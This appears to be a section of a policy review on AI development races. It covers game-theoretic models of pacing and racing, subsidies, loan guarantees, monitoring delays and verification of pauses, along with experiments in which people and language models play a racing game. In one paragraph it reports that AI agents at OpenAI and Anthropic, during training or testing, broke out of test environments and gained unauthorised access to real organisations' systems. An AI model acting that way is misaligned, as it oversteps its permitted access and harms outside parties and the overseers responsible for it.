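Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. Each firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, the fastest it can go. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow the further the leading firm is above the threshold.

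A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh look for two kinds of equilibria: those in which the firms always race, and those in which firms with equal capability pace themselves by staying at the threshold as it rises. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it unless waiting would cost too much.

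The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster. The table gives their three regions, with an example in which α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Danger of racing | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; level firms never pace forever |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
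| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they both race instead of both pacing. Racing is better for both of them if the danger is below this limit. The upper limit is the extra growth that one firm gets from its own faster progress if its rival's path stays the same. If the danger is above this limit, a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never punish it for racing.

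Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead can wait at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival follows the pacing strategy, both then stay at the threshold for good. If the rival always races, waiting provides only a short period of safety, and the leader loses its lead and about 1.5 per cent of its payoff. A modest subsidy could cover that loss, but it would achieve little unless it also changed the rival's plans.

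A credible pledge might therefore matter most in the middle region, though this is an inference from the model and depends on the pledge's terms. Suppose the danger is 0.8 whenever a firm is above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The table gives one firm's payoff if both start at the threshold and each chooses once and for all whether to pace or race.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
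|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Race | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If one lab commits to moving slowly whatever its rival does, the rival will race and get a payoff of 0.43, and the lab will get 0.26. If the lab instead commits to moving slowly only while its rival does, and to racing otherwise, the rival gets 0.36 if it races and 0.40 if it moves slowly, so it moves slowly.

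If the danger were below 0.5, this conditional pledge would fail, because the rival would rather have both firms race. If it were above 1, the rival would pace even if the lab's pledge were unconditional, so the condition would add little. Between 0.5 and 1, a subsidy contract that held a lab to a slow pace regardless of its rivals would be worse than one that released it when they raced. Each firm must also notice quickly what the other is doing, so hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

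Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when racing is more dangerous, when firms care more about the future, and when safety advances faster. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the limits would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and a danger of 0.8 would be in the top region. This suggests that a government could support restraint by funding safety research that every lab can use.

The two models predict different effects from this kind of funding. In Gan's model, safety research makes a given speed less dangerous, so labs go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a faster-rising threshold lets firms that pace themselves grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. Which effect is stronger in practice may depend on whether a lab expects rivals to notice and respond if it speeds up.

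### People and language models playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited about 340 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

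The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split them if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

The pay-offs encouraged players to match each other when the maximum risk was high. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player whose opponent was always safe would earn 59 points on average by always being safe and about 49 by always being unsafe. If the opponent was always unsafe, the player would earn about 5 by always being safe and 27 by always being unsafe.

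The data did not support either of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and a test of their attitudes to risk did not predict how they played. In further analysis, the researchers found that players tended to respond to their opponent. For a player who was level and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

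This is weak evidence that speeds are strategic complements. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, and they warn that it does not show that one player's choice caused the other's. Each game had only two players, and with two players Gan's condition always favours following. A player's unsafe choices could cause a setback only for that player, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared danger.

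Language models played the same game very differently from one another. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five rounds played by seven models with those of the human players. People chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the model's position in the race.

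Pham and colleagues also tried races between three, four and five copies of the same model, and found no steady change as the number of players rose. Instructions had a much larger effect. In the models tested this way, telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence about the models and their instructions than about how a company would respond to a rival's pledge.

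If labs behaved like the human players, a lab that slowed down would give its rivals two reasons to take fewer risks, because their opponent would be cautious and they would be ahead. But the lab itself would be behind, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. The longer the lab kept its pledge while its rivals went faster, the further behind it would fall and the more tempted it would be to break the pledge.

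## Whether public money can buy a lead to spend on safety

Instead of paying a lab to go slowly, a government could give a safety-minded lab money or computing power without conditions, in the hope that the lab will get far enough ahead to take its time. Nobody would then have to define a slow pace in a contract or prove that the lab had broken the contract.

### Why a leader can afford caution

The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster,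 and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team hates to lose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is no more than

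Δ / *e*.

With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 lets the leader be 40 per cent safe, and a lead of 0.5 lets it be completely safe.

Funding a lab that starts out behind can go wrong. The next table applies the same formula to a case where a government funds a lab that trails its rival by 0.2.

| Capability the subsidy adds | Who leads | Highest safety the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rival, by 0.2 | 40% |
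| 0.1 | Rival, by 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | Neither | 0% |
| 0.4 | Funded lab, by 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.7 | Funded lab, by 0.5 | 100% |

The first 0.2 of added capability makes everyone less safe because it brings the labs closer together, and the next 0.2 only restores the original level of safety. If the funded lab had started ahead, any added capability would have improved safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the formula depends only on the enmity of the team that is behind. A race can therefore be safer with a cautious lab in second place than with the same lab narrowly in front. Suppose the cautious lab would hardly mind a safe win by its rival, so its enmity is 0.2, while the rival's is 0.5. If the cautious lab trails by 0.2, the rival can be completely safe and still win. If a subsidy puts the cautious lab 0.2 ahead, it can be only 40 per cent safe and still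 win.

*Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising finding that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. A lab that learns it is just behind also learns how much safety it would have to give up to win. This complicates the case for using a subsidy to influence rivals, since it works only if they can see it.

### Splitting compute between performance and safety

Armstrong and his co-authors take capability as given, so their model has no place for a subsidy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let labs buy it. Each lab buys computing power, or compute, at a price *r*. It puts an amount *P* into performance and an amount *S* into safety. Its performance is

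*p* = *BP*^β,

and its safety is

*s* = *AS*^α / *p*^θ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. Safety is expressed as odds, so *s* = 9 means the lab has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is large, a more capable system needs far more safety work to remain equally safe. It can be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are safe.

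A lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the labs' total performance. If σ is the probability that no disaster occurs, the lab's expected payoff is

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*P* + *S*).

A lab gains 1 from a safe win and loses *d* in a disaster. In the main version, every lab can cause a disaster independently, while in the alternative only the winner can.

Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, a government subsidy that makes compute cheaper for all of them makes the world less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute, and a lab with safety odds of 9 to 1 puts four times as much compute into each. If θ is 0, its safety odds double and the risk of disaster falls from 10 to 5 per cent. If θ is 1, the odds stay the same. If θ is 2, they halve, and the risk rises to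 18 per cent.

A general programme of cheap compute therefore helps only if safety work can keep up with performance. The evidence that it can is thin. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. But polite answers from models of one size are little evidence about the dangers of models that can do AI research.

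### How large the subsidy must be

The second finding is the strongest argument for unconditional support. If a disaster would harm the labs, the government can push the risk as close to zero as it likes by making compute cheap enough for just one lab. The other labs can then barely compete, so the funded lab can stop worrying about performance and spend its compute on safety.

A little calculus shows what happens to the labs left behind. When every lab can cause a disaster and θ is positive, no lab will let its own chance of causing one rise above

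*q*(1 − *q*) / (θ(*q* + *d*)),

because beyond that point extra performance costs it more in danger than it gains in the race. If θ is 2 and *d* is 1, this ceiling is 8.3 per cent for each of two evenly matched labs. When one has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the ceiling falls to 2.4 per cent for the leader and 4.1 per cent for the other. A lab with almost no chance of winning gains little by cutting corners, and it still has a disaster to fear. If disasters cost the labs nothing beyond the lost prize, this last reason disappears, which is why the finding requires *d* to be above zero.

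Jensen and colleagues find, however, that a small compute discount for one lab makes a disaster more likely when θ is not too low. The funded lab uses some of the discounted compute to go faster, and the race remains close enough for its rival to keep competing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of their paper, adds that safety can be especially bad when one lab has only a small advantage, because the labs behind it may trade safety for a chance to catch up.

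The next table applies the model, with illustrative numbers, to two labs that start level. Performance and safety grow with the square root of compute, every lab can cause a disaster, and a lab loses as much from a disaster as it gains from winning. The table gives the funded lab's price as a percentage of its rival's, and its compute as a multiple of what it would use without a subsidy. Safety productivity is set so that the risk starts just below 10 per cent in both cases.

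| Funded lab's chance of winning | θ = 1: price | Compute | Risk of disaster | θ = 2: price | Compute | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 9.6% | 100% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 43% | 2.2 | 9.4% | 30% | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 5 | 9.0% | 6.5% | 10.5 | 9.7% |
| 80% | 5.4% | 12 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 66 | 8.0% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 40 | 6.3% | 0.02% | 1,400 | 4.9% |

When θ is 2, subsidising a lab so that it pays only 6.5 per cent of the normal price for compute still leaves the world slightly less safe than no subsidy would. When θ is 1, every discount helps, but the funded lab needs twelve times its original compute to reduce the risk by a sixth. A lead is expensive because performance here grows with the square root of compute, so a lab needs 81 times its rival's compute to reach nine times its performance. If performance grew faster with compute, a lead would cost less.

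The finding also depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues warn in a footnote that the finding doesn't strictly hold if performance is valuable in itself, for example because labs want advanced AI sooner even without competition. A real lab with a large lead can earn more by improving its models further. Anthropic has promised to delay in one such case, but it decides for itself whether the case applies, so a government that bought it a lead would be relying on the promise as well as the money.

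### Which lab to fund

If the government can afford only a modest discount, it has to choose which labs, if any, should get it. Jensen and colleagues considered two labs, one twice as productive as the other at performance work, and let any funded lab pay half price. When θ was moderately high, the safest policy was to fund only the more productive lab, because that took some competitive pressure off the leader. When θ was higher still, the safest policy was to fund neither lab, and funding only the more productive one was the next safest.

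At low values of θ, the better lab to fund depends on who can cause a disaster. If every lab can, funding the weaker lab is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to invest less. If only the winner can, funding the stronger lab remains better unless θ is below −1.

To study safety-minded labs, Jensen and colleagues model two labs that differ only in how hard they think safety is. One correctly believes that safety productivity is 10, and the other believes it is higher. When they disagree only moderately, it can be better to give the discount to the overconfident lab. When the overconfident lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is always better to give the discount to the other lab. This last result does not hold when every lab can cause a disaster.

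Even in the favourable case, Jensen and colleagues compare a subsidy for one lab with the same subsidy for its rival. Funding the cautious lab can be better than funding its rival and still be worse than funding nobody. They report that subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the world less safe.

Neither condition looks secure for today's labs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records how rival leaders reacted when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Such statements are easy to make, and some of these leaders may be less worried than they sound. But the statements don't suggest that Anthropic's main American rivals think safety is trivially easy.

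A lab also seems able to cause harm without winning the race. The OpenAI agents that hacked into outside companies were still in internal training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The accidents at both labs were far from catastrophic.

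A lab might also count as safety-minded because it thinks a disaster would be worse, rather than harder to avoid. Jensen and colleagues find that, in this case, funding the less cautious lab is better under many assumptions. If the cautious lab gets the money, its rival takes more risks to keep up, and the cautious lab's own safety spending may not make up for that. If the less cautious lab gets the money, it can race a little less hard, and the cautious lab will not take many extra risks to catch it. In one example, where one lab thought a disaster would be twice as bad as the other did, funding the less worried lab was safer at every value of θ shown. But with safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, funding the more worried lab was safer when θ was high.

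This is the same logic as in the race between a lab that minds losing and one that does not. It describes how rivals react to competition, and a government would be unwise to reward recklessness because of it, since a lab that knew of such a policy would have a reason to look reckless. Jensen and colleagues also note that the reasoning about safety-minded labs does not apply to a lab that cares only about safety, because every lab in the model wants to win.

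The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some support to the claim that a lab that falls behind takes more risks. They also built a model of the game in which successful strategies spread, and found that the race could favour players who respond to their opponent by being unsafe. The experiment's participants played only for points, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a company.

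It may also be hard to find a lab that stays cautious under competition. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) describes a game in which players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology before using it against each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but weaken the technology in the contest. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if they weigh winning against catastrophe differently. If labs behaved this way, a funder could correctly identify the most safety-minded lab and still find that it restricted its technology no more than the others did.

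Jensen and colleagues reached their four findings by computation rather than mathematical proof. Their program gives each lab a trial strategy, replaces it with the best response to the other labs' last strategies, and repeats this until the strategies stop changing. They accepted a finding if it held for every combination of assumptions they tested, focusing on combinations that seemed realistic, so the findings are best read as regularities of this model. The model also assumes that labs know each other's beliefs, choose only once, and cannot enter or leave the race. The warning about small subsidies needs less support than the more hopeful finding about large ones, because a single plausible case is enough to show that unconditional money can backfire.

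### More resources when few labs compete

In Jensen's model, labs can buy as much compute as they are willing to pay for. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the probability that its AGI destroys everyone ("doom") but delays the AGI's arrival.

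When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm shifts a larger share of its resources to speed. Development gets faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, each firm expects to lose rather than gain by achieving AGI, but it still races. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

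Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom more likely if there are many firms, but less likely if there are few, because firms then spend some of the money on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

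This result is more encouraging than Jensen's for small subsidies, but it concerns money for every firm in a concentrated industry. Money for one lab could have a different effect, since it also changes the balance between rivals. A government would also need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical point. One would expect leaders in an industry above that point to warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI, but leaders below it would do the same if they thought the prize was worth a considerable risk.

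The rest of the paper's policy advice is more about commitment than money. According to the UChicago Harris article, if one company can convince others that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Pledges help more consistently in this paper than in Gan's model, where rivals follow only if the prize is large enough. But an unconditional grant isn't such a commitment, because the recipient can still spend it on moving faster.

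The government could get around this by running a cautious lab itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding one can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful. But it would also add a competitor, which in the same model normally makes the race riskier, so its caution has to reduce risk by more than its entry adds. It can also offer a safer route only if it has a real chance of building AGI first, so a public lab that was years behind might make no difference.

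### What a decisive lead would cost

Improving a frontier lab's chance of winning would be expensive. At the rate Epoch AI reported for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure. If the earlier table applied to a lab of that size, raising its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent would cost the government between $50 billion and $80 billion a year. This would lower the risk of disaster by 0.2 percentage points if θ is 1, but raise it by 0.6 points if θ is 2. An 80 per cent chance of winning would cost about $450 billion a year in the cheaper case.

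These figures are rough, since they assume two evenly matched labs, treat all of Anthropic's spending as part of the race, and let the funded lab buy twelve times as much compute without driving up the price. The last assumption understates the cost of the subsidy. A government could instead favour a lab that was already well ahead, or take compute away from its rivals, and either would change the figures. But a grant of a few billion dollars clearly falls in the range where the models predict a small benefit or some harm.

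The labs' own spending commitments are larger still. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A public grant of $5 billion would be about 1 per cent of that.

Long-term contracts for compute also commit a lab to speed. A lab that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them can do more training at almost no extra cost, up to the contracted amount, so rivals who know about the contract should expect it to train more. The contract does not fix the lab's pace, because the lab can use the chips to serve customers or study safety instead. But it has to earn enough to pay for the chips, and it may lose customers if its models fall behind.

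Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that this capital "bets on speed" and will prevent the companies from slowing down. That is too strong, since Anthropic began its training delay after signing these agreements, but the capital probably does push companies to move faster. An unconditional grant could relieve some of that pressure by paying part of the bill, but the lab would still have the chips and a strong incentive to use them.

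Investors can also cancel out the effect of a subsidy. If public money replaces what the lab would have raised privately, the lab gains no lead. Rivals' backers may also invest more if the subsidy makes them worry about losing. Jensen's model leaves out this second reaction because it holds the rival's price of compute fixed.

Even a lead that survives all this may be short. Amodei's remarks imply that the best American lab leads by roughly three months. In Gan's calibration, three extra months of safety research make each later stage of development about 23 per cent less dangerous, so a subsidy that bought another three months would be valuable but would leave most of the danger in place.

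### Whether a guarantee makes a lab bolder

A loan guarantee looks cheaper than a grant because the government pays only if the lab fails. The guarantee lets the lab borrow at a lower rate, which could help it survive a period of slow development. It also gives lenders less reason to care what the lab does with their money.

Suppose a lab needs to borrow 100. A careful plan will certainly return 115. A risky plan has a 60 per cent chance of returning 150 and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected return is 90. Lenders who can see the plan, and who need only break even on average, will ask for 100 back if it is careful. If it is risky, they would need 167 when it succeeds, which is more than the 150 it returns. The owners therefore choose the careful plan and make 15. If the government guarantees the loan, lenders ask for 100 in either case. The owners still make 15 from the careful plan,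 but they now expect to make 30 on average from the risky one.

Germany provided a test of this argument among banks. State and local governments had guaranteed the debts of public savings banks, and private banks complained that this was unfair. In 2001 Germany and the European Commission agreed to phase out the guarantees by 2005. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014), Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler compared the savings banks' lending before and after the decision with that of German banks that had never had the guarantee. The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers and charged the remaining ones more. The change was greater at savings banks that had benefited more from the guarantee, and it did not appear at the banks that had never had it.

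This is good evidence that the guarantee had encouraged the savings banks to take risks. It applies less directly to AI, because a bank's main risk is that borrowers will not repay, and its creditors can judge that reasonably well. Lenders to an AI lab may know little about the danger of its next model, and they have no reason to charge for harm that would fall on strangers. A guarantee can only remove discipline that lenders were providing, and for a lab that discipline probably applies more to commercial gambles, such as a huge training run that may not pay off, than to catastrophe.

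A guarantee could also make a lab more careful. In Gan's model, a promise to keep every lab in business would do so because a lab would lose the benefit of that promise in a catastrophe. The German banks' guarantee, by contrast, covered the losses they were risking. The effect on a lab therefore depends on which failures the government covers. A guarantee against losing customers during a delay would support caution, whereas one that covers whatever the lab borrows for its next data centre would subsidise risk-taking.

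A government could give lenders a reason to care about risk by guaranteeing only part of the loan. If it guaranteed half in the example, lenders would require a repayment of 133 to finance the risky plan. The lab's owners would then expect to make only 10 from that plan, so they would go back to the careful one. But the careful lab could already borrow at the lowest rate, so it would gain nothing from the guarantee.

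## What rivals and funders can check about a lab's pace and safety

The foreign firm in Brander and Spencer's model knows enough to work out how much its subsidised rival will export. The rivals of a lab that is paid to move slowly know much less about it. The lab may withhold its best model for months, it does most of its research in private, and nobody outside can tell how much its leaders fear a catastrophe.

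A lab can also use a safety subsidy to free its own money for faster development. Suppose a lab planned to spend 100 on safety research, and a government gives it 50 for the same purpose. The lab can cut its own contribution to 50 and put the other 50 into a larger training run. Its accounts will truthfully show that all the public money went to safety, even though the lab does no more safety research than it had planned and moves faster.

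A lab's payoff from slowing down depends on whether its rival notices. In both of the earlier games, if lab 1 slows from 4 to 2 without its rival noticing, the rival stays at 4 and lab 1's payoff falls from 16 to 12. If the labs' speeds are complements, lab 1 wants its rival to notice the slowdown, but if they are substitutes, lab 1 is better off hiding it.

### When a rival sees the lab's pace imperfectly

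Rival labs usually know something about each other. Staff change jobs, suppliers talk, and each new model reveals what a lab could do a few months earlier. But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in what rivals observe may eliminate the advantage of committing first.

A simplified version of the game in which the speeds are complements shows why. Lab 1 irrevocably chooses a speed of 2 or 4. Lab 2 then gets a report of that choice, accurate 99 per cent of the time, and chooses a speed of 3 or 4. The table lists lab 1's payoff first, then lab 2's.

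| | Lab 2 goes at 3 | Lab 2 goes at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 goes at 2 | 22, 33 | 12, 32 |
| Lab 1 goes at 4 | 24, 15 | 16, 16 |

If reports were always right, lab 1 would choose a pace of 2. Lab 2 would respond with a pace of 3, and lab 1's payoff would be 22 instead of 16.

Now suppose that one report in 100 is wrong and that both labs are certain lab 1 will go at 2. If lab 2 gets a report that lab 1 went at 4, it concludes that the report is wrong and still goes at 3. But if lab 2 goes at 3 whatever the report, lab 1 can get 24 by going at 4, so the labs cannot both be certain that lab 1 will go at 2. The only equilibrium in pure strategies (where neither lab randomises) is for both to go at 4, as they would if they chose at the same time. The same is true if only one report in a million is wrong.

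*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. The example has another equilibrium, in which lab 1 goes at 2 in 99 per cent of cases and at 4 in the rest. A report that lab 1 went at 4 is then as likely to be true as false, so lab 2 does equally well at 3 or 4. If lab 2 responds to such reports by going at 4 about a quarter of the time, lab 1 does equally well at 2 or 4. Lab 1's average payoff is 21.97, almost what it would get under perfect observation. In this example, an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as fewer than a third of the reports are wrong.

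To test which equilibrium people would play, Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. When 1 per cent of reports were wrong, the number of first movers who made the commitment rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10 per cent were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. With perfect reports it was never above 17, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Followers mostly responded as the first movers hoped, so the results favour van Damme and Hurkens.

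The theoretical evidence is less favorable to them. Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag studied many ways players might learn the game over time. Almost all could lead to the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage, and many led only to that one. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger allowed for more players and found that a little noise can eliminate some outcomes of the game with perfect observation, but that for almost all payoffs at least one of those outcomes approximately survives.

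A rival may also have to pay for its information, and *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of looking can destroy the value of committing. A rival that is sure what the lab has done won't pay to check, and a lab that expects no check has no reason to move slowly. But commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds that commitment keeps its full value in one equilibrium of a contest where the player who moves second can buy more precise information.

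The students in Huck and Müller's experiment knew the exact error rate and learned the truth after every round. A lab may never find out whether what it heard about a rival was right, and it makes such choices only a few times. Relying on labs to reach the favourable equilibrium by themselves would therefore be risky.

Under a penalty of 3 per unit of speed, lab 1 does better at speed 2 than at speed 4, whichever speed lab 2 chooses. Lab 2 can therefore predict lab 1's speed without a report of it, as long as lab 2 knows the contract and trusts whoever measures the speed. This is a strong reason to prefer a binding contract to restraint that rivals only observe.

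Bagwell's problem returns if rivals are unsure about the contract itself. Once rivals had planned around the charge, a lab and its funder could be tempted to drop it in a private letter, so rivals need to see both the contract and any later changes.

### How quickly a rival notices

Accurate information can also arrive late. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, which each can do only once. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits lasts until both have stopped.

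If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. The limit is the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither firm develops the technology past that point in any equilibrium.

With a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In the main example in *Racing to Ruin*, if the numbers are annual rates, a year of racing carries a 63 per cent probability of disaster, a firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The next table gives one firm's expected payoff, measured in years of its current profit.

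| What the firms do | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster is an equilibrium if firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped. In their example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years, because racing is worth so little that a firm would take even a slim chance of stopping its rival in time. When monitoring is fast, each firm still prefers to stop second, which pushes the technology past the limit, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

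Doubts about the rival do more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops. If both firms put the probability that the other is willing to stop at 50 per cent and the average delay is one year, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 1.5 per cent. But if they put that probability at only 8 per cent, the effect of faster monitoring becomes uneven:

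- With an average delay of between 2.3 and 4 years, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing until disaster.
- With a delay of between 7 months and 2.3 years, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With a delay of less than 7 months, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium for two willing firms.

When news about rivals arrives faster, a lab loses less by continuing to race until it has proof that its rival has stopped, so labs become less willing to stop together on trust. Stopping first becomes safe only when the news arrives even faster. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore make matters worse among labs that deeply distrust one another.

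In the example, a payment equal to 0.44 years of profit would persuade a firm to stop even if it expected nobody to follow. The payment would do more good if a public contract also convinced the rival that the firm was the willing type, because the rival would then be more inclined to stop too. The model takes these beliefs as given, and it doesn't include temporary pauses like those labs have promised.

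### Why verified restraint gets harder to sustain

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause in which two countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. One country starts six months ahead. The other initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Because this source shrinks as the gap closes, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted.

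The leader has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and respond, but that time gets shorter as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more of it and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that the other catches in time gets 1, because the other resumes racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the probability of catching it in time is at least

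(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 0.32.

As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that probability at 32 per cent. Both countries pay for the inspections and will leave the agreement once it is worth less to them than racing.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Country's payoff after paying for inspections | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | 1 |
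| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, when the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

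Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates tell us little about a real treaty. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it requires only that computing power keep growing while the models stay the same. In this model, the effect would stop if the agreement also froze the computing power available for research. Under the 32 per cent standard, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so the agreement fails badly if someone has misjudged what a rival has to gain.

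Labs in one country may have even less time, because the gaps between them are smaller. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement is possible at Gan's original inspection cost, but one can start at half that cost. A government could probably inspect its own companies more cheaply than a foreign power's, since it can demand records and punish lies.

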